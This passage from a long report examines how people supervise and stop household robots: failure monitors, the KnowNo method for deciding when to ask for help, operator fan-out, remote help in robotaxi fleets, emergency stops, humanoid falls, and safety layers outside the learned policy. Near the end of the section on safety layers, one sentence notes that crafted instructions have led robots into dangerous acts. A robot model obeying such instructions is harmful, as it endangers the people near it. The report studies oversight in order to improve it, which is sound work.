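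How much harm a false alarm does depends on what it triggers. A two-second pause is a minor nuisance, but a call to a remote operator takes up somebody's time. A parent who has dismissed nearly three false alarms for every real one may also dismiss a real one.

### A robot can finish its task and still hurt someone

All these monitors are trained or calibrated on whether the robot completed its task or a step of it, which is a poor indicator of danger.

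| What happens in the kitchen | Task | Danger to the child |
|---|---|---|
| The robot drops a plastic cup on the way to the sink | Failed | Little or none |
| It swings the hot pan over her head and sets it down in the sink | Completed | Serious |
| It waits until she has left and runs out of time | Failed | Little or none |
| It drops the pan beside her | Failed | Serious |

When the robot passes the pan over the child's head, successive chunks may agree and the task is on schedule, so there is nothing to trigger Sentinel's consistency check or the progress probe. A run like this in the calibration data would count as a success and help define normal behaviour. If the robot instead waits for her, it falls behind schedule and the probe's score rises. An operator who then told the robot to carry on would be overriding its decision to wait, which was the safest thing it had done.

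Some of the tests do include unwanted side effects. Bhardwaj and colleagues had a real robot arm move an open bag of coffee without spilling any and pick up one spoon without pushing another off the plate. On the coffee task, the probe's AUROC was 0.66, and 0.60 when the task was new to it. Sentinel's fast check looks for erratic movements because, as Agia points out, they can knock things over or create hazards, but he still scores the monitor on task completion. These results therefore don't show how often any of the six monitors would warn of harm to a person.

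To measure that, researchers would need runs with a dummy or a simulated person near the robot. They would have to label each moment by the distance, speed and contact between the robot and the person, and by what the gripper was holding, whether or not the task succeeded. Danger to people would be even rarer than task failure, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. If one task in 10,000 puts somebody in danger, a monitor that catches 90% of these cases with 5% false alarms gives about one real alarm in 550. No person could usefully check them all. Sensors that slow the arms whenever anybody comes near avoid much of this problem, because they measure the distance directly and an unnecessary slowdown delays the task by only a few seconds. However, they would respond the same way whether the robot was holding a hot pan or a cold one.

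## When should a robot call a person, and how many robots can one person supervise?

Most monitors raise an alarm after a task starts to go wrong. A robot can also ask for help before it moves, when its planner can't tell which of several next steps the person wants. In the kitchen, it might ask whether the hot pan belongs in the sink or on the stove. If the parent isn't there to answer, the question may go to a remote operator who is also answering questions from many other robots.

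### How a robot can decide to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, presented KnowNo, which they believe was the first method to apply conformal prediction to planning in language. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a text description of the scene, then proposes four next steps, A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
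2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter becomes that option's score. Scoring whole sentences works badly because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.
3. The software keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

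Engineers set the threshold much as they do for a monitor, but from N past scenes in which they have marked the correct option. For a permitted error rate ε, it is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th highest score that a correct option received. If f(x, y) is the score of option y in scene x and t is this threshold, the robot keeps the set

C(x) = {y : f(x, y) ≥ t}

As long as new scenes come from the same conditions as the old ones,

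P(the correct option is in C) ≥ 1 − ε

Suppose engineers have nine past scenes and accept an error rate of 20%. The correct options in those scenes scored 0.92, 0.85, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.12. Since (9 + 1) × (1 − 0.2) = 8, the threshold is the eighth-highest score, 0.30. The robot now has to decide what to do with the pan.

| Next step | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| A. Put the pan in the sink | 0.48 | Yes |
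| B. Put the pan on the stove | 0.34 | Yes |
| C. Leave the pan on the table | 0.11 | No |
| D. Put the pan in the dishwasher | 0.05 | No |
| E. An option not listed here | 0.02 | No |

The robot asks "sink or stove?". A parent who wants the pan left alone isn't offered that option and has to halt the robot. The task then counts as a failure, but a harmless one. The outcome could have been worse if the sink had scored 0.8, because no other option could then have reached 0.30 and the robot would have picked up the pan without asking anyone.

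For a job with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the lowest score that any correct step in the job received, so the guarantee covers the whole job. They calibrated on 400 scenes, which took an hour and a half to label for single decisions and about four hours for longer jobs.

In an office kitchen, a wheeled robot with an arm was given tasks such as throwing away a rotten apple or putting "the bowl" in the microwave when one of two bowls was metal. With help, it settled on a correct plan in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%. Without help, it did so in 62%. It asked for help in 67% of trials. With a simpler rule, which adds options until their combined score passes a set level, it had to ask in 81% of trials to do equally well. In a second test, an arm sorted toy food on a table over 50 trials, with a target of 75%. It completed 74% of the trials with help and 38% without,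 but it asked at least one question in 92% of the trials where help was available.

That is a lot of questions for a household. The robot asked so often partly because the tasks were deliberately ambiguous and partly because the language models date from 2023. The threshold compensates for a weak model by making the robot ask more. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E, the method still met its target, but the robot needed help in 86% of cases.

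Later methods try to reduce the number of questions. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) has the model retrieve worked examples of why people judged a plan safe or unsafe. The model then scores the options, and fewer unnecessary ones remain in the set. *Explore until Confident* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of calibration to a model that sees images. The robot keeps looking around until it is confident enough to answer a question about the building. A robot that can do this could check whether the stove is free instead of asking someone.

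### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee covers choosing a plan but not carrying it out. In the office kitchen, the robot had a correct plan for 87% of the tasks but completed only 76%.

It also depends on the text description of the scene. If the software that writes it leaves out the child, the model may assign high confidence to the sink, in which case the robot won't ask for help. Ren and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

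Like a monitor's false-alarm limit, the guarantee no longer holds in a home unlike the places used for calibration. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration scenes with the people it will live with. That seems feasible for preferences, such as where the cups go, but much less so for rare dangers, since few families will produce many examples of a child walking in on a hot pan. Even in a familiar home, the promised rate is an average over all scenes, so a robot that plans correctly 85% of the time could be right about nearly every towel and wrong about half the pans.

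Option E is for cases where none of the proposed steps is right. If E is in the set, the person can tell the robot what to do instead. But the model that failed to propose the right step also has to detect that the step is missing. If it assigns high confidence to a bad option, E is left out of the set and the robot acts on that option.

Finally, the person has to answer correctly. The proof assumes this, and in the food-sorting test the researchers simulated the person's preferences. A parent busy with the child may say "sink" simply because the robot mentioned it.

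### How many robots one person can help

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a formula for the number of robots one person can operate. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time each intervention takes. Each robot uses up IE / (IE + NT) of the operator's time, so the limit, which they call fan-out, is

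fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE = NT / IE + 1

A robot that works alone for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of help takes up two of every 22 minutes of an operator's time, so one person can operate at most 11 such robots. With 11, the operator can keep up only if each call starts just as the last one ends, and has no time to rest or to deal with a call that runs long.

Real calls overlap, so the table below uses a standard queueing model. Working periods average 20 minutes and interventions average two minutes, both varying randomly, and a robot that calls while the operator is busy waits its turn.

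| Robots per operator | Time operator is busy | Calls that have to wait | Average wait over all calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 9% | 11 seconds |
| 3 | 27% | 18% | 24 seconds |
| 5 | 44% | 35% | 56 seconds |
| 8 | 66% | 59% | 2.2 minutes |
| 11 | 84% | 79% | 4.3 minutes |

With 11 robots, the operator has nothing to do for 16% of the shift, yet a robot that calls waits more than four minutes on average. The number of robots one person can supervise therefore depends on how long a robot can safely wait. Four minutes hardly matters for an arm that has stalled over an empty table, but even the 11 seconds in the top row is too long for a robot holding a hot pan near a child. That robot has to reach a safe position by itself before it calls.

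Actual fan-out is lower still, because the effort per robot rises with the number of robots. The operator has to remember what each one was doing, and Olsen and Goodrich note that working memory holds only a few such details. Because thinking time is hard to observe, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measure how many robots people keep active and how long each stays active, then calculate the interaction effort from those measurements.

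A manufacturer could raise neglect time by slowing the robot down, which would improve fan-out even though the robot would take longer to clear the table. With full teleoperation, neglect time is close to zero and fan-out is close to one, so 1X needs one employee for each NEO session in progress.

### Which robot gets help first

When several robots are waiting for help, software has to decide which to help first. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared rules for doing this while the robots learned from the help they received. It measured return on human effort, the fleet's successes divided by the time people spent helping, adjusted for the number of people and robots.

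Their own rule ranks stuck robots first, then robots whose policy is uncertain, then robots at risk of getting stuck. At first it leaves stuck robots idle so supervisors can spend their time on demonstrations that improve the policy. In simulation, 100 robots with ten supervisors learned to walk on two legs, walk on four, or turn a cube in one hand. The rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. But the supervisors were trained programs with perfect knowledge of every robot and no delay when switching between them.

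When two real people supervised four robot arms pushing a cube across a table, the new rule's advantage over the others shrank to a small margin. One reason was that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes. A policy trained on their choices looks uncertain even when nothing is wrong, which takes up a supervisor's time. *IIFL* (2023), a follow-up from the same laboratory, uses a model that can represent several good ways of doing a task, and reports 4.5 times the return on human effort of earlier methods in physical block-pushing. *Sirius-Fleet* (2024) instead predicts the results of a robot's next actions and calls a person if they look abnormal. It adjusts its criteria as the policy improves, so calls become less frequent.

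These methods all aim to keep fleets productive. In homes, the order in which robots get help would have to change, so that a robot about to drop a pan comes before one that has already stopped, which can usually wait.

### What happens to the people who watch

Supervising a reliable machine is hard because people's attention fades over time. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer jump round a blank dial and report the occasional double jump. They missed more double jumps after the first half-hour. An operator who spends an afternoon watching a robot fold laundry, looking for occasional mistakes, has a similar task.

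People who monitor automation also lose track of the situation. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after the failure. Understanding declined less when people had made part of the decision themselves. Endsley and Kiris attribute the decline mainly to people receiving information passively instead of actively processing it.

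Trust makes this worse. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people were poor at noticing failures of an automated system that had been consistently reliable, but only when they had other tasks to do at the same time, as most parents do. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette and colleagues, 2016), all 26 participants followed a robot guide through a smoke-filled building in a staged emergency, although half had seen it navigate badly minutes earlier. They may have suspected that the emergency was staged, which weakens the result as evidence about real fires.

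Lisanne Bainbridge described the longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial process control. Automation takes over the easy work and leaves people with the cases it can't handle, while depriving them of the practice they need to handle them. A later experiment suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a simulator with the automation switched off. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, but they had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. By analogy, after months of quiet shifts, a remote operator might still move a gripper well but be slower to see why the robot was in trouble.

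Four remedies follow from these findings, and each has a cost.

- Selective alerts remove the need to stare at a screen, provided that few of them are false. But the operator then joins a situation halfway through, with no idea what led up to it.
- Practice keeps skills alive. Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator sessions if that wasn't possible. Few owners of a household robot would do either.
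- Better displays can shorten the catching up. A useful one would replay the seconds before the call as well as showing the present scene.
- Fewer robots per person leaves time to understand each call, but it costs more in wages.

Endsley and Kiris's result is also a reason to ask people to decide rather than watch. KnowNo does this by having the person choose the robot's next step. It could be improved by always listing "leave it alone" as an option, whatever score that option gets, so that a tired operator doesn't have to think of it.

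### Evidence from self-driving fleets

Self-driving cars and trucks provide the best current evidence on remote help at scale. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work, and all seven replied, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks. At six of the companies, staff only give advice, and the vehicle decides whether to follow it. At the seventh, Tesla, staff can also drive a car remotely at low speed as a last resort.

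| Company | What remote staff can do | Hours and breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give advice | 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks |
| May Mobility | Suggest a manoeuvre or approve the vehicle's own proposal | Shifts of 7¾ hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, or drive at up to 10 mph | About 7.5 hours of active work, two 15-minute breaks and lunch |
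| Waymo | Give advice; some can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, which has happened only in training | Nine-hour shifts, such as 5 am to 2 pm |

The differences in shift length suggest that the industry hasn't agreed on how long a person can do this work well. Error rates by hour of shift would help settle the question, but none of the companies published them.

The only staffing figure comes from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), which reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half the agents work in the Philippines. Agents take requests from a shared pool rather than watching particular cars, and they usually answer within seconds. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the car resolves most of its questions before an agent replies.

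This ratio rules out continuous remote driving. If all 3,000 cars were on the road at once, each could use, on average, at most 84 seconds of an agent's time per hour. But that is enough for eight ten-second answers, so requests may not be rare. The ratio alone therefore doesn't prove what Human Progress concludes from it, that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without help.

Data on how often staff step in would settle the matter, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* found that all seven companies refused to disclose it. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is misleading, because a car may ask even when it can confidently proceed. That doesn't justify withholding the data, since companies could publish both the number of requests and the number where the answer changed what the car did. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at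 George Mason University quoted in Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, thinks the companies don't disclose the figure because it would show how limited their systems are. Markey has since urged federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Two incidents show how remote help can fail. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the spike in requests created a backlog and added to the congestion. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, at least three cars got in the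 way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, so they had trouble getting through to report the problem.

The queueing table and much of the research on fan-out assume that robots call independently of one another. Crandall and Cummings (2007), for example, assume that each robot has a separate task. But a power cut can make hundreds of robotaxis call at once, and a staffing level based on an average day is then too low. The cars can also obstruct each other. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles every car separately.

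In the other incident, a Waymo car asked a remote agent for help. According to Markey's office, federal accident investigators found that the car relied on the agent's incorrect answer and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The companies had all claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A vehicle can reject a path that would hit something its sensors detect, but it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer to a question it couldn't resolve itself.

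Some of the companies' practices address these problems. Zoox says in its letter that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and withdraws robotaxis from service if necessary. Waymo recertifies its agents every six months. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway.

### What does not carry over to a home

Pulling over is the main thing a home robot can't copy. A car that stops at the roadside is usually safe, although the ambulance in San Francisco shows that this depends on where it stops. A robot holding a hot pan has no equivalent that works everywhere, and may need to set the pan down on a clear, heat-resistant surface out of the child's reach before it can wait for an answer.

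Remote advice is also easier to give for driving than for handling objects. A car that can steer itself may need only "Go round on the left." If a gripper has caught a pan by the rim, the operator may have to move the arm directly, which takes their full attention. Home robots would also call more often. Figure's robot had a 44% failure rate in unfamiliar homes. At that rate, if each task took five minutes and each failure led to a two-minute call, a robot would work for about 11 minutes between calls, and the theoretical limit would be between six and seven robots per operator. Many households would want the table cleared at about the same time in the evening, so calls would bunch together even without a power cut.

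Self-driving companies can also choose who helps. They check driving records, test for drugs and train people for weeks, whereas the person nearest to a home robot may be a grandparent or babysitter who has never seen it. Motional, another of the seven companies, gives its agents no access to the cameras and microphones inside the car, but a remote operator can't help a robot in a kitchen without seeing into the room. A family that wants remote help has to accept that a stranger may look in whenever the robot requests it.

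## How can a person stop a robot or take it over?

For a robot that can't simply pull over, whether a red button helps depends on what the motors do after somebody presses it.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways of stopping that differ in when the power goes off. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains how the company applies them to its arms, and its *Glossary* describes what happens to the arm's path.

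| Category | What the machine does | Likely effect on an arm holding a hot pan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its path and the pan may tilt |
| 1 | Stops under control, then cuts power | The arm slows along its planned path, and the brakes then hold it |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps power on | The motors hold the pan still, but software could move it again |

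According to the motor manufacturer JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine. The stop must also override every other function. A category 2 stop doesn't qualify. It leaves the motor powered, so faulty software could restart it.

Machines also have protective stops, which a sensor can trigger when somebody comes too close. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, part of a manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, describes a protective stop that is category 1 by default, so the motors bring the arm to rest and the controller cuts their power after about one second.

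These categories specify how a movement ends but not where. That is usually good enough for a welding arm behind a fence. In the kitchen, the pan may be above the child when the parent presses the button, and all three categories would leave it there. It would be safer for the robot to move the pan slowly away from the child, set it down on a heat-resistant surface, let go and then switch off. This could count as a category 1 stop with an unusually long controlled phase, but it takes several seconds and requires software that can find the child and a clear surface. If that software malfunctions, the parent must still be able to cut the power. A home robot therefore needs two commands, one for "put it down safely" and one for "power off".

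### Why a humanoid can fall when the power goes off

The kitchen robot has a wheeled base and stays upright without power, but a two-legged humanoid has to keep adjusting its legs to balance. In t3n's *Warum humanoide Roboter ihre eigenen Sicherheitsregeln brauchen*, Aaron Prather, who chairs an IEEE study group on humanoids, says the red button doesn't really work for these machines. A humanoid that loses power will probably fall, he says, and that may be more dangerous than letting it keep walking.

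Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to Mint. A rigid body 1.8 metres tall and leaning five degrees takes about 1.3 seconds to fall, and its top hits the floor at roughly 7 metres a second. A humanoid would probably fold at the knees and fall differently, but a small child would still have little time to get out of the way. At a trade fair in March 2025, Agility's humanoid, Digit, had been carrying boxes for some time when it collapsed face down onto the concrete and dropped its load.

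Agility proposes delaying the power cut. Its chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told t3n's source that the robot needs time to reach a safe state. It could slow down gently when a person comes near, and perhaps put down its load and get onto its hands and knees before switching off. The robot can do this only while it has power and enough working joints.

David Reger, founder of the German company Neura, told Mint that when a joint fails, the company's 176-pound humanoid tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. In June 2026, one of Neura's robots walked on stage at the Computex trade fair with a tray of Qualcomm equipment and fell backwards. Qualcomm blamed a lost connection that had triggered a safe-fall mode, according to Inc. Russia. If that is correct, a protective function made the robot fall, and in a direction where somebody could have been standing.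 It also seems unnecessary for a robot with working legs to fall when it loses a connection, since it could stand still or crouch instead.

Other makers avoid the problem by using wheels. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. Its co-founder told Mint that the robot "will not fall", although a step or a hard enough push can tip over any free-standing machine. 1X's NEO has legs, but its body is soft, and at only 30 kilograms it would land with much less energy than a 90-kilogram machine falling from the same height. SMARTmania reports that NEO nearly fell while closing a dishwasher in an early press trial.

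The remaining option is to keep people at a distance from the robot. At one American warehouse, walls or laser barriers separate Digit's work area from the human staff. A robot 1.8 metres tall needs at least that much clear floor on every side, which few kitchens have, and more if it might throw its load.

### The planned standard for robots that balance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a safety standard for this type of robot. According to BSI, the British standards body, existing standards don't fully cover these robots. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the one for service robots, ISO 13482, doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

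The new document, ISO 25785-1, had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish around May 2028. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who leads the ISO working group, takes the same view. A crouch and a controlled collapse could then both comply, so a buyer couldn't tell from the certificate which one the robot will do when somebody presses stop.

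The standard will not cover the kitchen. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits it to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for other settings. It also leaves out two hazards that matter for home robots:

- loads that can themselves create danger, such as molten metal or acid
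- robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control

A pan of hot oil seems close to the first exclusion, and a humanoid that a remote employee steers around a house seems close to the second. ISO plans a second part on integrating such robots into workplaces. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that a French trade magazine's guide reviewed five ISO texts meant to cover the safety of humanoids and legged robots, none of which ISO had published at the time. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lag behind the technology, although most of the research concerned physical safety.

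### How far an arm travels before it brakes

An arm moving at speed v covers a distance d before it starts to brake:

d = v × (reaction time + network delay)

Suppose a remote operator sees a child on a video feed and takes one second to react. Sending the video and the stop command over the network adds 0.2 seconds in total. An arm moving at 1 metre a second then travels 1.2 metres before braking starts. An automatic protective stop on the robot that reacts in 20 milliseconds would reduce that distance to 2 centimetres.

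The arm still needs room to brake, and the child may be running towards it. The last column below assumes that the arm slows by 5 metres per second every second, stopping in 0.2 seconds, and that the child runs at 1.6 metres per second throughout.

| What starts the stop | Delay | Arm travel before braking | Gap needed to avoid contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard protective stop | 0.02 s | 2 cm | 0.47 m |
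| π0.7's policy, at its slowest | 0.6 s | 60 cm | 1.98 m |
| Parent holding a stop button | 1.0 s | 1.0 m | 3.02 m |
| Remote operator | 1.2 s | 1.2 m | 3.54 m |

The parent stops the arm only slightly sooner than the remote operator because human reaction time makes up most of the delay. A network with no delay would reduce the arm's travel by 20 centimetres. For a remote operator to stop the arm within 2 centimetres, it would have to move at less than 2 centimetres a second, which is too slow for clearing a table.

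The 20-millisecond figure is hard to meet. NEO's cameras take 90 images a second, according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), so up to 11 milliseconds can pass before the next image begins. That can leave only 9 milliseconds to process the image, find a person in it and apply the brakes. A proximity sensor in the arm may be faster. Even a protective stop that takes 100 milliseconds limits the arm's travel to 10 centimetres, a twelfth of the distance it would travel if a remote operator had to stop it.

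A robot may have less than a second to slow or stop near a person, keep its balance, hold on to a load during a stop, or respond to a lost connection, so these responses have to be automatic. People can make slower decisions, such as where to put a pan, whether the robot may start again, and whether somebody should take over by remote control. They also need a stop button for dangers the sensors don't recognise. A proximity sensor wouldn't react to a bottle of bleach, but a parent who sees the robot reach for it to wash the cups may have several seconds to press the button.

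### Safety layers outside the learned model

An automatic stop is most useful if it works even when the learned policy is wrong. One way to do this is Simplex, an arrangement that the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a switch between them. At each step, the switch checks whether the simple controller could still make the robot safe if the capable one ran for one more step. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately.

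For an arm with an empty gripper, the simple controller can be a brake. At the speeds in the table, a switch that checks every 20 milliseconds has to act while the child is still at least 47 centimetres away. When the child is farther away than that, the policy may output any movement. Engineers need to trust only the switch, the brake and the distance sensor, and don't have to understand why the policy chooses a particular movement.

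The guarantee also depends on whether the simple controller can make the situation safe from any state in which it takes over. If the robot is holding a hot pan, braking may not be enough. A routine that finds a clear surface and sets the pan down has to interpret the scene, so a controller that includes one is no longer very simple.

A control barrier function intervenes more gradually. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the robot's situation x that is zero or positive when the situation is safe, for example the distance to the child minus a minimum distance. If u is the movement command, the safety layer allows only commands that satisfy

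ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α · h(x)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant that sets how quickly the robot may use up its safety margin. As h approaches zero, the permitted approach speed also approaches zero. If the inequality always holds, h never falls below h(0) · e^(−αt), so a robot that starts out safe remains safe. When the policy proposes a command that breaks the rule, the software replaces it with the nearest one that doesn't:

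u* = the u that minimises ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α · h(x)

Suppose the minimum distance is 0.3 metres, the child is standing 0.5 metres from the gripper and α is 2 per second. Then h is 0.2 metres, and the distance may shrink by at most 0.4 metres a second. If the policy proposes approaching at 1 metre a second, the software slows the arm to 0.4. If the child is also walking towards the arm at 0.5 metres a second, the arm has to back away at 0.1. A wall behind the arm may make this impossible, and then no permitted command exists. The example assumes that the arm can change speed instantly, but engineers have to allow for its real acceleration when they design h.

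Both methods need accurate information about where people are and how they are moving. If the detector misses a child crouching under the table, the software can calculate that the inequality holds while the arm moves towards her. The software also has to know what the gripper holds, because a pan extends the arm's reach. Strawn and Sokol (2023), in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots*, note that a robot often doesn't know what the people around it intend to do. Engineers can assume the worst case, but this makes the robot less useful. If the arm in the example always allowed for a child suddenly running at 1.6 metres a second, it would have to retreat whenever she was within 1.1 metres, even if she was sitting still.

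These layers work best for dangers that engineers can express as a distance, speed, force or angle. They could limit how far the pan tilts, for instance. It is much harder to write a function that distinguishes juice from bleach or recognises that a toddler will pull a chair over to the pan after the robot has left. The pan's heat could go into h only if the robot has a sensor that measures it. Crafted instructions have led robots into dangerous acts. An independent distance limit would still apply in such cases, but it wouldn't stop a robot from carefully putting something harmful within a child's reach.

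### What manufacturers are selling

Nvidia is developing a safety system for robots called Halos. According to Business Report's summary of a Bloomberg article, it combines onboard computing, external sensors and software that continuously evaluates the robot's surroundings. If one system misreads a situation, another is supposed to be able to override it. Nvidia's Amit Goel told Mint that the company's new safety system for humanoids stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and otherwise lets it keep working.

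These are the company's own claims, and neither account includes the system's reaction time or how often it misses a person. Goel also says the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often. This could prevent needless stops, because the safety software would know what the robot was about to do, but it could also make the layers less independent. If the main model misclassified a crouching child as a cushion and the safety software relied on that classification, both would make the same mistake. External sensors help because a ceiling camera may detect a child whom a table hides from the robot. Fort Robotics sells controllers that combine information from several such sensors.

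The MR-1 arm from Mantis Robotics (2026) detects objects around it and adjusts its speed. The inspection company SGS has certified the arm to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849, and Mantis says all of its safety functions meet Performance Level d, the second-highest of five levels of reliability. But the MR-1 is a factory arm with a reach of 90 centimetres, and certification of its proximity sensing doesn't cover what a learned policy might do with an object such as a pan. The arm can also move at up to 10 metres a second. At that speed, it travels 20 centimetres during a 20-millisecond delay, so it has to slow down well before anyone is close.

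The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) relies on mechanics instead. Its wheeled humanoid, AIR, has motors in its torso that move its light arms through tendons, so the arms give way on contact. The company says safety comes from how the robot is built, not from software limits. Light arms reduce the force of a collision whatever the policy does, but the robot could still injure someone with a knife or a hot pan. Manufacturers are testing AIR, and the company plans to obtain the European CE marking in 2027.

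### Taking over by remote control

Once the robot is safe, a person may want to take over and move it directly. The robot first has to hold a stable position while the operator works out what it was doing and what it is carrying. The software then has to discard the rest of the policy's last action chunk, so that only the operator is commanding the arms.

When an operator takes over, their hands will rarely be in the same position as the robot's, so the robot's arms would jump if they copied the operator's hand position directly. The software can avoid this by following only the changes in the operator's hand position after the handover. When the operator returns control, the policy starts again from new images and may resume what the operator has just stopped, unless somebody changes the instruction.

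Delay makes precise work difficult. With a total delay of 0.2 seconds, a robot hand moving at half a metre a second travels 10 centimetres before the operator's response to an image reaches it. Operators can compensate by moving the robot slowly, or making a small movement and waiting to see the result. The automatic protective stop should stay on throughout, because a person controlling the robot reacts no faster than one watching it.

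The clearest example in a home product is Expert Mode, 1X's name for the remote sessions that NEO owners can book. The expert works in the United States and sees the room through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, at about adult eye level. While the expert is connected, rings of light where the robot's ears would be change colour. The owner can also control the robot with a phone app and a headset from anywhere. Besides the owner's permission for each session, given by voice or phone, SMARTmania describes three privacy limits:

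- 1X promises to blur people in the video.
- The owner can mark rooms that the robot may not enter.
- The owner can stop 1X from using the household's data to improve the robot, which is otherwise one purpose of these sessions.

Booking protects the family from unexpected visits, but it also means they can't count on Expert Mode in an emergency. If the robot gets stuck with a hot pan at dinner time, no expert will be watching unless the owner has arranged it. Blurring can hide details an operator may need to see, such as whether a child is looking at the pan or reaching for it. It also leaves the rest of the home visible, including letters on a table. Forbidding the robot to enter a room keeps that room private, but then the robot can't clean it.

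In the early press trial, an operator remotely controlled all of NEO's movements, and the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. At that pace, an expert could finish a job that the robot had failed at but couldn't act quickly enough to protect someone from a falling pan.

There is no evidence yet from customers' homes. After customers reserved 10,000 robots in five days, 1X began full-scale production in California in April 2026 and sent the first units to its own employees. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported plans for the first private deliveries by the end of the year. In November, SMARTmania reported that deliveries to some American customers were still expected before the end of 2026, with other countries to follow from 2027.

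### Incidents in public

Humanoid makers told Mint they knew of no case in which one of their robots had seriously hurt or killed someone. A few incidents have drawn wide attention, but the confirmed facts are often less dramatic than the videos of them.

The best-documented incident took place in Macau in March 2026. Arora (2026), in *Humanoid robot “arrested” after frightening elderly woman in Macau*, reports that a 70-year-old woman stopped in the street to look at her phone, then turned round and saw a Unitree G1 standing behind her. She felt unwell and went to hospital for a check-up, and later left. Police said the robot hadn't touched her. They led it away, which prompted jokes about an arrest, and warned the 50-year-old man who was operating it remotely. He said the robot had stopped because it couldn't get past her. A person was therefore in control the whole time, and stopping was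 the right thing to do. But the woman had no warning that the robot was there, which a sound or a light could have given her.

Two other cases are less clear. Mint mentions a humanoid that danced uncontrollably at a restaurant, but doesn't give the restaurant's location or a cause. It also mentions one that kicked a small child during a performance in China. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended", while witnesses remembered it differently. Even if the engineers are right, the robot made its planned movement with a child within reach, and no protective stop prevented the kick.

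## How can people keep track of a robot that changes after delivery?

A parent may learn how quickly the robot's arms stop and which words make it put a pan down, but a month later the robot may move faster or respond differently to the same words. It can change when it stores new memories, trains further on its own experience, or receives an update that the developer sends to a whole fleet.

### Memory, training and updates

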